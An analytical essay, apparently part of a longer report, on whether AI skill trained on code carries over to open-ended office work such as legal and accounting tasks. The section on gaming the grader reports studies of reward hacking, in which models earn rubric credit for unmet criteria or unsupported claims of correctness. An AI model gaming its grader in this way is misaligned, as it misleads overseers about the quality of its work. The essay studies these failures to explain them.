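Dario Amodei thinks the carry-over is strong. In his early 2026 interview with Patel, he said Anthropic already saw "substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't", though he gave no figures. He compared this to early pretraining. In his account, OpenAI's GPT-1 was trained on a narrow collection of text, mostly fiction, and getting better at predicting it didn't help much with other tasks. When GPT-2 was trained on a broad sample of the web, models began to do things they hadn't been trained to do, such as roughly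 continuing the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices. Amodei argued that reinforcement learning is broadening in the same way, from mathematics contests to code and now to many other tasks.

He was 90% confident that AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. His one basic uncertainty was about work that is hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, writing a novel or making a discovery like CRISPR, the gene-editing technique. If he was wrong, he thought, models would master all work that can be checked and many of their skills would carry over, but they would still be unable to do some of the work that can't.

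Patel replied that focusing on verification suggests doubt about generalization, since people get good at both work that can be easily verified and work that can't. He also asked why companies were building training environments to teach models to use Slack, an office messaging program, if the models would soon learn such things as they worked. Amodei answered that Anthropic wants enough variety in training for the model to generalize, as GPT-2 did, and doesn't aim to cover every skill.

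The GPT-2 story supports a narrower claim than the one Amodei draws from it. The web contains nearly every kind of writing, so GPT-2's training data included something related to most of the skills it picked up. Reinforcement learning can also expand into more fields, but while its rewards come from automatic checks, it covers only the parts of those fields that can be checked that way. The story is therefore a good reason to expect carry-over between checkable tasks, but a weaker one to expect improvement at work such as writing novels. Companies can also use human judgement to reward a model, but any resulting improvement is not carry-over from checkable work.

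Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see "a growing chasm between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks", though they expect AI to keep improving quickly. Part of their evidence is CRUX, a project in which they had leading agents do open-ended AI research and write papers about it. Expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. These are first results from a very demanding kind of work, and the researchers plan to repeat the test with newer models.

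Ability can carry over from checkable tasks to open-ended ones even as the gap between them grows. Suppose a round of training raises a model's score from 40 to 80 on checkable tasks and from 20 to 35 on open-ended ones. The gap has more than doubled, from 20 points to 45, but the model is also much better at open-ended work. Amodei could be right about this model, and so could Kapoor and colleagues. A lawyer deciding whether to use it would care more about whether 35 is good enough than about the gap.

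### Experiments on carry-over

*SWE-RL*, a 2025 study led by researchers at Meta, found some carry-over from code. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.3 70B, one of Meta's open models, on bug repairs from public pull requests. They rewarded the model for how closely its change resembled the human programmer's, without running any tests. The trained model solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified and also improved on five kinds of task that weren't part of this training.

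Three of those five tasks were still about code, and the other two were mathematics and general knowledge. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the score rose from 63.2% to 73.7%, but most of the gain came from giving answers in the required format. With more lenient marking, it rose only from 70.9% to 73.7%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, the score barely rose, from 86.5% to 86.8%. A copy of the model trained to imitate example repairs got worse on average across the five tasks.

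The training method also mattered in mathematics. In their 2025 study *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues compared more than 20 open models and found that most of those that had become good at mathematics hadn't improved much in other areas. They then trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone. The copies trained with reinforcement learning improved in other areas too, while those trained by imitation often lost general abilities. Imitation changed the model's internal workings and word choice far more than reinforcement learning did, which may explain the loss.

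The gains also seem to be smaller for tasks that are less like coding. In the *daVinci-Dev* experiment, the training helped far more with programming than with science.

All these tests have an answer key, so they measure carry-over from one checkable task to another. Amodei and Patel disagree about carry-over from checkable tasks to work without an answer key. To measure that, a company could train two copies of a model with the same amount of computing, one on code and one on something else, and have lawyers grade legal memos from both without knowing which copy wrote which.

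The closest evidence from 2026 is about what finished models can do. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement. Models failed to design new AI tests and, Newsroom America reports, fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Their extensive training on code and mathematics evidently wasn't enough, but they might have done even worse without it, so the result doesn't show how much ability carried over.

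Rankings of the leading models suggest that a model can lead in other work without leading in code. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics part but scored 164 on the software part, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came first on GDPx, a test covering 11 fields from finance to biology, although Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call it bad at software engineering. If ability in other fields came mainly from code, the best coding model would probably lead in those fields too. But these models are all very good at code by any earlier standard, so small differences at the top are weak evidence against carry-over.

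### How agents do on office work

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han et al., 2026) is one of the broadest tests of professional work. A team led from the University of California, Berkeley, collected 1,490 tasks with the help of more than 250 professionals. Many are projects that took the professionals days or weeks to finish in their own jobs. The agent gets a virtual computer with the input files and the usual software, and has to produce the finished file. A program then compares the result with the expert's version. Many tasks also have a condition that the agent must meet to score at all. For example, it scores zero if its instructions for a cutting machine would make the tool collide with something, however accurate the finished part would have been.

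The best system, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, earned full marks on 24.0% of the public tasks. It passed 38.1% of the easiest group, 22.7% of the middle group and none of the hardest. Claude Code with Fable 5 passed 22.0% overall. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026), a press report from July, gives 26.2% for the best system. By either figure, the best system completed about one task in four.

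Newer models score higher. OpenAI reports 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra, 55.5% for Claude Opus 5 and 53.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also reports 48.7% for Fable 5, more than twice the pass rate in the original paper, so the two sets of figures clearly use different measures. The newer measure probably gives credit for partly finished work. GPT-6 Astra is therefore better than Fable 5 at these tasks, but its score doesn't mean that it completes 59.3% of them.

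The results also vary by field. Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 earned average scores (with partial credit) of about 55–85% in computational mathematics and in agriculture and the environment, 50–55% in business and law, and less than 25% in education. Sun and colleagues suggest this is partly because models get far more practice with tools in fields close to code. If so, skill with code seems to carry over only to a limited extent, but they didn't test the explanation.

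Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, judged the results by the standards they expect of human colleagues. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the test covered six models and 11 tasks, including designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. The top scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the grading rubric. That doesn't mean 65% of their work was usable, because a colleague may have to redo an article that meets most of the criteria but gets the main point wrong. The newer models in Hong's later test still fell short of Epoch's standard for an employee. Eleven tasks from one small research organisation can't represent office work in general, but they include open-ended work that most benchmarks avoid.

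Some experienced users rate the same models much more highly. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, says AI is now "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He thinks the remaining gaps are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors. He also says this standard excludes most jobs, because using a computer is only part of them. A model could therefore come close to his standard and still fail Epoch's.

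### Why the scores are hard to compare

Other tests of office work give very different results. In ORGWorld, agents work through simulated nine-hour days in which their responsibilities keep changing. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days, while 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%. On GDPx, the best score was 12% when the test came out in early November.

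Much of this variation comes from how the developers chose the tasks. Sun and colleagues started from a government list of occupations and tried to cover all digital work. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) call that approach a mistake. They chose fields where they expect companies to pay the most for the best models, and left out government, real estate and insurance. A model that improved only at insurance work could therefore score higher on Sun and colleagues' test without scoring higher on GDPx.

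Developers also make tests hard deliberately, because a test that every model passes can't rank them. The hardest group in Agents' Last Exam consists of tasks on which most agents score zero, so low scores there partly reflect how the group is defined. Coding tests get harder too. GPT-5.5 scored 82% on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, while the newer GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.3% on version 4.0. Because difficulty varies between tests, the gap between that 37.3% and ORGWorld's 69.6% doesn't show that AI is better at office work than at using a command line.

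The method of grading also matters. *Agents' Last Exam* rejects any task without a checkable result. It excludes "Design an RPG game with monsters" but accepts copying an existing game, because a program can compare the copy with the original. *ShellBench* (2026) describes several other methods. In GDPval, professionals from 44 occupations compare a model's work with a human's without knowing which is which. This can cover work that has no single right answer, but a model can win with something that neither the client nor the expert would call good. In APEX-Agents, an AI judge grades banking, consulting and legal tasks against a rubric. The benchmark also reports how often an agent succeeds in all of eight attempts, which is much harder than succeeding once.

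Agents' Last Exam contains only tasks that a program can mark, so its results are also relevant to the argument from automatic tests. Agents failed about three-quarters of the tasks. Codex with GPT-5.5 passed 23.3% of those that need only a command line, compared with 82% on Terminal-Bench. The tasks in Agents' Last Exam are longer, which explains some of the difference. But the possibility of automatic checks doesn't seem to help agents much in a field until somebody has built the checks and trained models on them.

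### Is other work improving as fast as coding?

It is safer to compare two models on the same tests than to compare scores on different tests. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra. The last column of the table shows how much of the distance to a perfect score the newer model covered:

share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (100 − old score)

| Test | Kind of work | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Share of the gap closed |
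|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 72.7% | 74.1% | 5% |
| FrontierCode, main set | Software engineering | 47.5% | 53.3% | 11% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line work | 37.3% | 57.9% | 33% |
| AutomationBench | Business workflows | 18.1% | 41.4% | 28% |
| OpenAI's internal data science tasks | Data analysis | 30.5% | 40.9% | 15% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional projects | 53.6% | 59.3% | 12% |
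| HealthBench Professional | Health care | 60.5% | 63.4% | 7% |

Coding scores didn't improve more than other scores between these two models. The gains on the three software and command-line tests range from 5% to 33%, which is as wide as the range across the whole table. The score on AutomationBench more than doubled. Its tasks use 47 simulated office applications and include company rules and misleading records, and a program checks the final state of the data.

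GPT-6 Astra's improvement on this test seems to support carry-over from code, but it could also come from direct practice. OpenAI says that it gave the model "targeted training for professional environments". If the model improved at business workflows because it practised them, the rise shows only that companies can train directly for checkable office work. Outsiders can't separate the two effects without knowing what was in the training. The test also suits automatic training, since a program can mark it.

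The gap between neat and messy tasks exists inside AI companies too. According to Naam, extrapolations from METR's tests gave task lengths 41 times too long for Google's real work, a larger error than for OpenAI's. The length of task that OpenAI's models could complete in real research also grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. Much of this research is presumably programming, so if there is a chasm, it may lie within software engineering, between well-specified repairs and decisions about what to build.

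### Searching 300 contracts with a script

Better coding can help with other work even if the ability itself doesn't carry over. An agent can write a program to do part of a lawyer's or accountant's job without having learned any more law or accounting.

Suppose a larger company is buying the online shop from the delivery example, and its lawyer wants to know which of the shop's 300 supplier contracts let the supplier cancel if the shop changes hands. Lawyers call this a change-of-control clause. An agent could divide the job into four steps:

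| Step | What a script can do | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Read the files | Turn all 300 into text and list any that came out blank | Very little |
| Search for the clause | Find "change of control" and any other phrase on a list | Knowing which other phrases have the same effect |
| Decide whether the clause covers this sale | Pass each contract to the model in turn, so that it skips none | The whole legal question |
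| Report the results | Fill in a spreadsheet and confirm that every quotation appears in its contract | Noticing what is missing |

Code helps a lot with the first step and is still useful in the second. A contract may let the supplier cancel if "a majority of the shares passes to a third party" without ever using the term "change of control". The script will find that phrase only if a person or the model thinks to add it to the list of search terms.

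At the third step, the agent has to interpret the clauses as a lawyer would. Writing code no longer helps, and neither does being better at programming. One clause might apply when the owner sells her shares but not when she sells the shop's stock and website. Another might make an exception for buyers in the same industry.

In the last step, code can catch a quotation the agent invented, but not a clause it overlooked. Suppose the agent reports that 60 contracts contain the clause and rejects 240. A lawyer could read 50 of the rejected contracts, chosen at random. If she finds no mistakes, she can be 95% confident that no more than 12 of the 240 contain the clause, but one of those could be the contract with the shop's most important supplier.

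In practice, agents rely heavily on scripts. Sun and colleagues report that 34% of the public tasks in Agents' Last Exam name a graphical program as the main tool, but agents mostly avoided such programs and used the command line. The researchers attributed about three-quarters of Claude Code's failures with Opus 4.7 to misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. They concluded that the main obstacle was a lack of specialist knowledge, and that agents fell back on improvised scripts because they didn't know how an expert would do the job.

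Office benchmarks therefore measure both coding skill and understanding of the work. A new model might find more of the right contracts because it understands the clauses better, or only because its script reads scanned pages that the old model's script missed. Developers could partly separate these causes by giving each model the contracts as plain text, without letting it run code, and checking whether the new model still did better.

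Scripts do have one advantage over a model's reading of a contract, because a person can inspect them and run them again. Similarly, Zhu and Cai say that a narrow coding agent with tests and a diff may be easier to verify than a stronger general model that works through an account on a screen.

### From Claude Code to Cowork

After Claude Code came out, users pointed out that it was a general-purpose agent, since a tool that can read, edit and create files in a repository can do the same in a folder of invoices. Anthropic responded with Cowork, which Nolan describes as a file management agent and essentially a user-friendly version of Claude Code for people who don't program. Boris Cherny said his team built it in about a week and a half, largely with Claude Code.

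The team worked so fast partly because the hardest parts, the model and the loop that lets it act on files, already existed, and partly because coding agents wrote most of the new product. The short build time is therefore good evidence that a company can quickly adapt a coding agent to other work on files, but not that the adapted agent does that work well.

As a modest example, Cherny has Claude Code message colleagues on Slack when they haven't updated a shared spreadsheet. The agent only has to find the empty cells and match them to names, which is close to programming. It would need a different skill to recognize that a colleague left her cell empty because the project is in trouble, and that Cherny should call her instead.

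## Which of coding's advantages can be built elsewhere

If ability trained on code carries over only partly to other fields, agents will need something like coding's five advantages in each new one. *Enterprise signals*, OpenAI's analysis of how business customers use its products, also attributes coding's lead to clear context, tests and the benefit to AI research. OpenAI thinks other office work moved more slowly because the tasks often come with little context, are hard to specify and have no clear criteria for success.

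Two jobs at the online shop show how much this varies. Each month, the accountant reconciles the shop's books with its bank statement. Suppose the ledger shows 48,200 euros and the bank shows 47,950. She finds a bank fee of 40 euros and a refund of 210 euros that nobody had recorded. Once she enters them, the totals match.

The shop's lawyer has a harder problem. A supplier is suing for 80,000 euros over a cancelled order and offers to settle for 30,000. A trial would cost the shop 15,000 euros in legal fees, whoever wins. If the chance of losing is 40%, a trial costs 0.4 × 80,000 + 15,000 = 47,000 euros on average, so the shop should settle. If the chance is 15%, the average cost is 27,000, and fighting is slightly cheaper. If the shop settles, nobody will know who would have won. If it fights, the verdict may take years, and the shop could lose under either estimate.

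These ratings are rough judgements:

| Condition | Monthly accounts | Settlement advice |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic reward | Mostly present, since totals must match | Hard to reproduce |
| Text and undoable steps | Can be built with a copy of the ledger | Present for drafting, but an accepted offer is final |
| Records | Present but private, since every closed month is a solved example | Private, and always missing the result of the other choice |
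| Ready users | Partly present, since an accountant can check each correction against the bank statement | Hard to reproduce, since checking the advice takes as much skill as giving it |
| AI companies' interest | Present, since they have accounts of their own | Expected revenue, and little need of their own |

### Grading with a rubric

Developers can train a model on work that has no automatic test by having another model grade it against a rubric. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, did this for medical and scientific questions. For each question, a strong model turned a reference answer into 7 to 20 criteria and labelled them by importance. An essential criterion had a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3, while avoiding a common mistake was worth 0.9. The model in training then wrote 16 answers, and a grader model marked each criterion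 as met or not met. Software calculated the reward:

reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria

From there, training works as it does with tests.

A rubric for the settlement advice might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Estimates the chance of losing and gives reasons | 1.0 |
| Compares the offer with the average cost of a trial, including fees | 1.0 |
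| Mentions the deadline for accepting the offer | 0.7 |
| Avoids presenting the estimate as certain | 0.9 |

A memo that leaves out only the deadline earns 2.9 ÷ 3.6, or about 0.81. But two memos that put the chance of losing at 40% and 15% can both earn full marks, although they lead to opposite advice. An experienced lawyer could add a criterion requiring an estimate between 30% and 50%, but the model would then learn to agree with that lawyer, who may be wrong.

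Gunjal and colleagues also tried having the grader read the whole rubric and give one overall mark, which worked better. They trained a small Qwen model and tested it on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians:

| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Grader gives a mark out of ten | 23.9% |
| The same, but the grader also sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
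| Grader uses a rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Grader uses a rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Grader uses a rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer alone accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement from 23.9% to 35.9%. Rubrics therefore work best where somebody already knows a good answer, and in the settlement case nobody can be sure what a good answer is.

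### How models game the grader

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested whether a higher rubric score means a better answer. They trained a small Qwen model on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one. Three leading models then regraded the answers with the same rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues had also used GPT-4o-mini as the grader in training.

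With the weak grader, the training score kept rising while the score from the three leading models levelled off. At each check, the researchers looked at the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met. In medicine, the share of these that all three leading models rejected rose from 39% to 65% with the weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one.

The grader made three kinds of mistakes, all about equally often. If a criterion required the settlement memo to state the deadline and the consequences of missing it, the grader might give credit for the deadline alone. It might also give credit for a reason the memo only implied, or for a general discussion of the contract when the criterion required a particular clause.

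Better graders didn't solve a further problem in the rubrics themselves. The three leading models compared answers from the original model with answers from the one trained with the stronger medical grader. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when given the rubric, but preferred the original's on 78.4% when they didn't have it. The trained model's answers were more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate.

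Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a reason. About 90% of the weight in their rubrics rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% for being correct or leaving something out. Listing what a settlement memo should mention is easier than listing every way it could mislead a client, which nobody can do. HealthBench's physician-written rubrics also put most of their weight (76%) on content, so a higher score there may overstate how much a model has improved. However, these findings depend on other models' judgements, and the researchers trained each version only once.

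*OPD Before RL* (2026) found that the grader could also give high scores to answers that merely claimed to be correct. When the researchers instructed it to quote supporting text and give no credit for such claims, the mean score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. At one point in training, all eight answers received full marks on 41% of questions. The model could learn nothing from the rubric in those cases, just as it learns nothing from a test when every attempt passes.

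Researchers have several partial remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly omits some criteria at each training step, so the model never trains against exactly the same list twice, and checks progress with a second, stronger grader. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faulty rubrics before training starts. Neither can supply a fact that nobody knows, such as the supplier's real chance of winning.

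### What training on office tasks has achieved

Despite these problems, training with rubrics can produce gains that an independent automatic check confirms. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, Mehta and Chen (2026) trained five versions of an open Nvidia model, each on a different kind of expert-written task. One version worked inside a simulated company with email, chat, a calendar, support tickets and files. Each rubric listed what the agent had to do and what it must not change. A grader examined the final state of the company's systems, and a forbidden change cut the reward to zero or below.

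This version's pass rate rose from 14.8% to 27.5% on AutomationBench, the test of business workflows that GPT-6 Astra had also improved on. Another group built AutomationBench and a program scores it, so the model can't have gained by appealing to a grader's preferences. The model also learned to check for information more often before acting, and the share of tasks on which it never opened the inbox or Slack fell from 74% to 41%.

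The penalties seem to have helped too. The trained version broke at least one rule on 32.5% of the tasks, down from 37.3%. A different version, trained only to answer questions about PDF documents, also completed more AutomationBench tasks than the original, but it broke rules on 40.0% of tasks, up from 34.7%. The two versions practised on very different work, so the penalties may not be the only reason for the difference.

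The version trained on documents improved from 10.4% to 24.2% on GDP.pdf, a set of questions about professional documents. AI agents audited the benchmark and judged 49 of its rubric criteria to be broken. With those removed and 27 others regraded under clearer instructions, the scores were 12.4% and 31.0%, so even the trained version fell short of full marks on more than two-thirds of attempts. Mehta and Chen work for Surge AI, which made GDP.pdf and sells expert-built tasks, so they have an interest in showing that such tasks are worth buying.

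Accounting relies less on rubrics, because a program can check much of the work. In *Spreadsheet-RL* (2026), reinforcement learning on spreadsheets raised a small model's success rate on profession-specific tasks from 8.4% to 17.2%, with the largest gain in finance. The training tasks came from online forums where people ask for help with formulas and tables.

But a check on totals alone would be easy to cheat. The shop's agent could make the books match by entering 250 euros as "sundry expenses", without finding the fee or the refund. A stricter program could require every new entry to correspond to a line on the bank statement. A rubric could cover what that program can't check, such as whether the agent put the refund in the right category. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes an experiment in which combining automatic checks with rubrics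 worked better than using either alone.

### Copies of office software

A model can practise on a copy of an office program, just as it can on a copy of a repository. Barber and Denain, writing in a newsletter from the research organization Epoch AI, gathered information from 18 people at AI companies and at start-ups that build training environments. Developers have made copies of Excel, Airbnb and the Bloomberg terminal, a financial data service. In the Excel copy, an agent might have to build a table of revenue by region, which a program then compares with a correct one.

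The prices they report date from around the beginning of 2026:

| Item | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Copy of a website | $20,000 |
| Accurate copy of a complex product such as Slack | $300,000 |
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely as much as $20,000 |
| Computing to train a model on one task | $2,400 |

One copy of a program can serve hundreds of tasks. If a developer pays $300,000 for a copy of an office program and $1,000 for each of 300 tasks, the total is $2,000 per task, which is less than the cost of the computing needed to train on it. A large AI company, at least, can afford this, but making the copy behave like the real program is harder. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many developers have an AI write "a buggy website which isn't useful".

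The shop's accounts would suit this approach. A developer could fill a copy of a bookkeeping program with a month of invented sales and payments, delete two entries and ask the agent to find them. The developer knows the right answer and can reset the task by reloading the database. A developer could also simulate a lawsuit, but the simulated judge would rule according to the developer's assumptions, which may be wrong in exactly the cases where a client needs advice.

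Graders also need to see the finished work. *Agent-R²* (2026) trains a small model on office tasks and uses software to convert slides and documents into images for the grader. For spreadsheets, the grader gets the formulas and recalculated values as well as images. The grader can then spot layout faults that a diff wouldn't show.

Once training is over, an agent has to work with a company's real files. OpenAI's plugins can connect its agents to a company's data and tools, such as a sales team's customer records. Few people outside OpenAI use them yet. Among the 10% of companies that use OpenAI's products most heavily, 21% of active users use plugins each week, compared with 9% at typical companies and 95% at OpenAI. Some software owners don't want agents using their products at all. According to Barber and Denain, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over a shopping agent and blocked most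 AI agents from its site.

A connector provides access but no way to undo mistakes. If the lawyer's agent accidentally emails the supplier the highest price the shop would pay, nobody can reset the negotiation. The shop could let the agent write drafts and require a person to send them, which protects against such mistakes but limits the agent's autonomy.

### Paying for the missing records

Programmers have published millions of tasks for free, whereas AI developers mostly have to buy tasks from other professions. Surge, Mercor, Handshake and Turing, which used to sell mainly human-labelled data, now also sell training environments. Supplying training data was already a large business before agents took off. SemiAnalysis, a newsletter about the AI industry, puts the 2024 revenue of Scale AI, then one of the biggest suppliers, at over $1.4 billion.

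Microsoft AI made its 265,617 coding tasks from public pull requests. At $200 to $2,000 each, the same number of office tasks would cost about $53 million to $531 million. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on training environments in a year, so cost alone wouldn't rule this out. Developers may also need far fewer tasks. *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (2026) describes training on fewer than 1,500 tasks from ten fields.

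The bigger difficulty is quality. People in the business told Barber and Denain that finding experts isn't especially hard, but managing them and checking their work is. One researcher wondered how to make sure contractors weren't just using language models. In very specialized fields, expert time can also run short. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), a study of agents for financial services, finds that experts have too little time to give the amount of feedback reinforcement learning normally needs. Its method combines a small set of criteria from experts with automatic checks on what the agent looked up.

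Developers can also generate tasks. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that creates office assignments around real public data and converts the data into the spreadsheets and documents a professional would receive. An agent can learn from such tasks to keep the figures in a report consistent with their source, but it can't learn how a particular company does things, because the company hasn't published that information.

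Work that people already do is a cheaper source of training tasks. Cursor, which makes a code editor, can create them from its users' activity. An accounting firm could do something similar with each client's closed months. It could restore the ledger to its state before the accountant's corrections, give it to an agent, and compare the agent's entries with the accountant's. Pull requests are turned into coding tasks in almost the same way, but the firm would need its clients' permission and probably couldn't share the results with other developers.

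Confidentiality is a more serious obstacle in the lawsuit. A lawyer's advice to her client is normally secret, and settlement terms often are too. Even a law firm that could use all of its own files would have no record of what would have happened if the client had chosen differently. It could test its estimates as a group, by checking whether clients lost about 40% of the trials in which their lawyers had estimated a 40% chance of losing. But disputes that go to trial differ from those that settle, so even a perfect record of verdicts would be an uncertain guide to the shop's case.

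### Somebody has to read it

Training can make an agent better, but it doesn't change who is responsible for the work. An accountant who signs off on books that an agent reconciled is still responsible for any mistakes in them. She can check each new entry against a line on the bank statement, which takes a minute or two. But a lawyer checking an agent's settlement memo has to read the contract and the correspondence and form her own view of the case, which is most of the work of writing the memo.

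Reviewing an agent's work takes a lot of time even when the work looks good. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, asked Claude Code to update a paper on voting by mail that he had published five years earlier. It gathered new data, ran the analyses and drafted a new paper with little prompting. Hall then hired a graduate student to audit the work by hand. The student found that the agent had missed some data and coded other data wrongly. Hall told Axios that the agent "very much needed an expert, Ph.D.-level student to oversee it quite closely".

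Anthropic has met the same limit on a larger scale. Wilmers and colleagues found that reading everything their agents produced would take the company's non-technical staff half their working week. Staff have begun to build tools to monitor the agents instead. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (2026) that 80% of delays in the company's Claude sessions come from agents waiting for a person.

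Law firms also need a supply of people who can review. Junior lawyers traditionally learn by drafting, which AI can now partly do. According to Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese account of Anthropic's interviews at American companies, law firms have started having junior and senior lawyers review AI drafts together so the juniors still develop judgement. This may work well, but it uses two people's time on one document.

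Companies can build some of this readiness by having agents attach a source to every figure, limiting what the agents may send, and training staff to spot typical mistakes. But they can't transfer a lawyer's liability to an agent, and they can do little to make checking advice like the settlement memo faster than thinking the case through.

### Can revenue replace the companies' own needs?

AI companies needed better programmers for their own work, but few of them need an agent to advise on lawsuits, so they would build one to sell. The commercial motive is now strong. LawFuel's *Harvey Gets Harvey Specter. Legora Gets a Judge and a Law* (2026) puts the combined value of companies that sell AI to lawyers at $20 billion, and argues in its headline that the AI labs "get the rent". OpenAI also credits part of its recent progress in office work to targeted efforts to improve on evaluations such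 as GDPval.

Revenue attracts AI companies to some kinds of work much more than others. One founder told Barber and Denain that these companies look for work that is both valuable and quantifiable, and that business software fits perfectly. Monthly accounts also fit, and AI companies have some need for this kind of work themselves. OpenAI's finance team uses agents to keep its profit-and-loss reports consistent and to follow up on banking projects. Settlement advice is valuable too, but it is hard to score, so the companies may spend their money elsewhere.

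Coding also gave AI companies hundreds of demanding users in the same building. Expected revenue doesn't provide such users in other fields, but a customer might. *How Fasken helped build Legora's AI tool it now uses firmwide* (Wilbur, 2026) describes a Canadian law firm that helped shape an agentic tool before adopting it. Such a partnership gives a developer criticism from experts who do the work, though probably more slowly than users in the same building would.

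### A hundred times as many lawyers

Agents are spreading outside engineering. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026), published in August, reports how the number of people at its business customers who use Codex each week had grown since February:

| Function | Growth in weekly users |
|---|---|
| Legal | 108-fold |
| Sales | 41-fold |
| Recruiting | 41-fold |
| Marketing | 26-fold |
| Engineering | 5-fold |

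These figures are little help in estimating how many lawyers use Codex, because OpenAI doesn't publish the starting numbers. If its customers had 10 lawyers and 1,000 engineers using Codex in February, they would now have 1,080 lawyers and 5,000 engineers. Engineering would have gained nearly four times as many users despite growing at a far lower rate. If there had been only one lawyer in February, there would now be 108, or about 2 for every 100 engineers.

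The closest figure to an absolute share covers all of Codex and dates from around June. Axios reports that knowledge workers made up roughly a fifth, or about a million, of Codex's more than 5 million weekly users, and that their number was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers. The figure doesn't show how many of them are lawyers or accountants.

It is also unclear how much of their own profession's work these people delegate. Nearly three-quarters of the messages that business customers sent to OpenAI's agents involved coding or operating computer systems or other agents. In design teams, coding alone made up almost 60% of messages. A lawyer who has Codex write a script to rename her case files counts as a user from the legal profession, even though the agent hasn't done any legal work.

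By June, Codex produced 64% of all the text that business customers got from ChatGPT and Codex together. Johnston and colleagues found much lower shares for the average engineer and the average user in a legal team. The figures differ because the 64% is a share of the total, so a few people who run agents all day count for far more than the many who rarely do. Heavy use doesn't prove that the tools are valuable. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI's 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn't address the biggest question* that OpenAI's companion study found no significant link between revenue per employee and how heavily staff used AI. The revenue figures came from before the companies adopted ChatGPT, so they can't show whether using it raised revenue.

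Anthropic's *Working with AI* (November 2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. The companies described few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing people's roles around AI. Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, notes that the sample included law firms, hedge funds and trucking companies, and that the researchers chose it for variety rather than to represent the economy.

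Some of the new users outside engineering were in effect programming. Huxiu reports that a former airport operations manager had built software to track vehicles, and that quality inspectors at a chemical plant with no programming experience had built a program to monitor filtration. The inspectors learned from Claude that it was written in Python. Other companies gave AI other kinds of work. Nine had cut back on outsourcing, including software development, customer service and legal work. But one company's chief investment officer found that an AI had based its financial forecasts on outdated assumptions, the kind of mistake that checking that the totals match wouldn't reveal.

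Reports on lawyers' use of AI are mixed. The tool that Fasken helped shape is now deployed to nearly 1,000 lawyers. In a LexisNexis survey in Britain, 15% of lawyers at large commercial firms said they depended completely on AI to do their work, according to LawFuel's *Legal AI* (2026). However, a lawyer can depend on an AI assistant without delegating a whole task to it, and a firm can give everyone a tool that few use for long jobs.

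Other fields are more cautious about AI. Law360's *As Law Firms Race To Adopt AI, Cost Concerns Grow* reports that firms feel pressure to adopt AI before their competitors do, but struggle to use it responsibly at a reasonable cost. The Information's *‘Skeptical’ Lawyers Highlight Growing Pains of AI Agents* reports that many executives expect office workers, especially those who aren't software engineers, to need time before they can use the latest tools effectively. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic describes business use of AI as being in its infancy.
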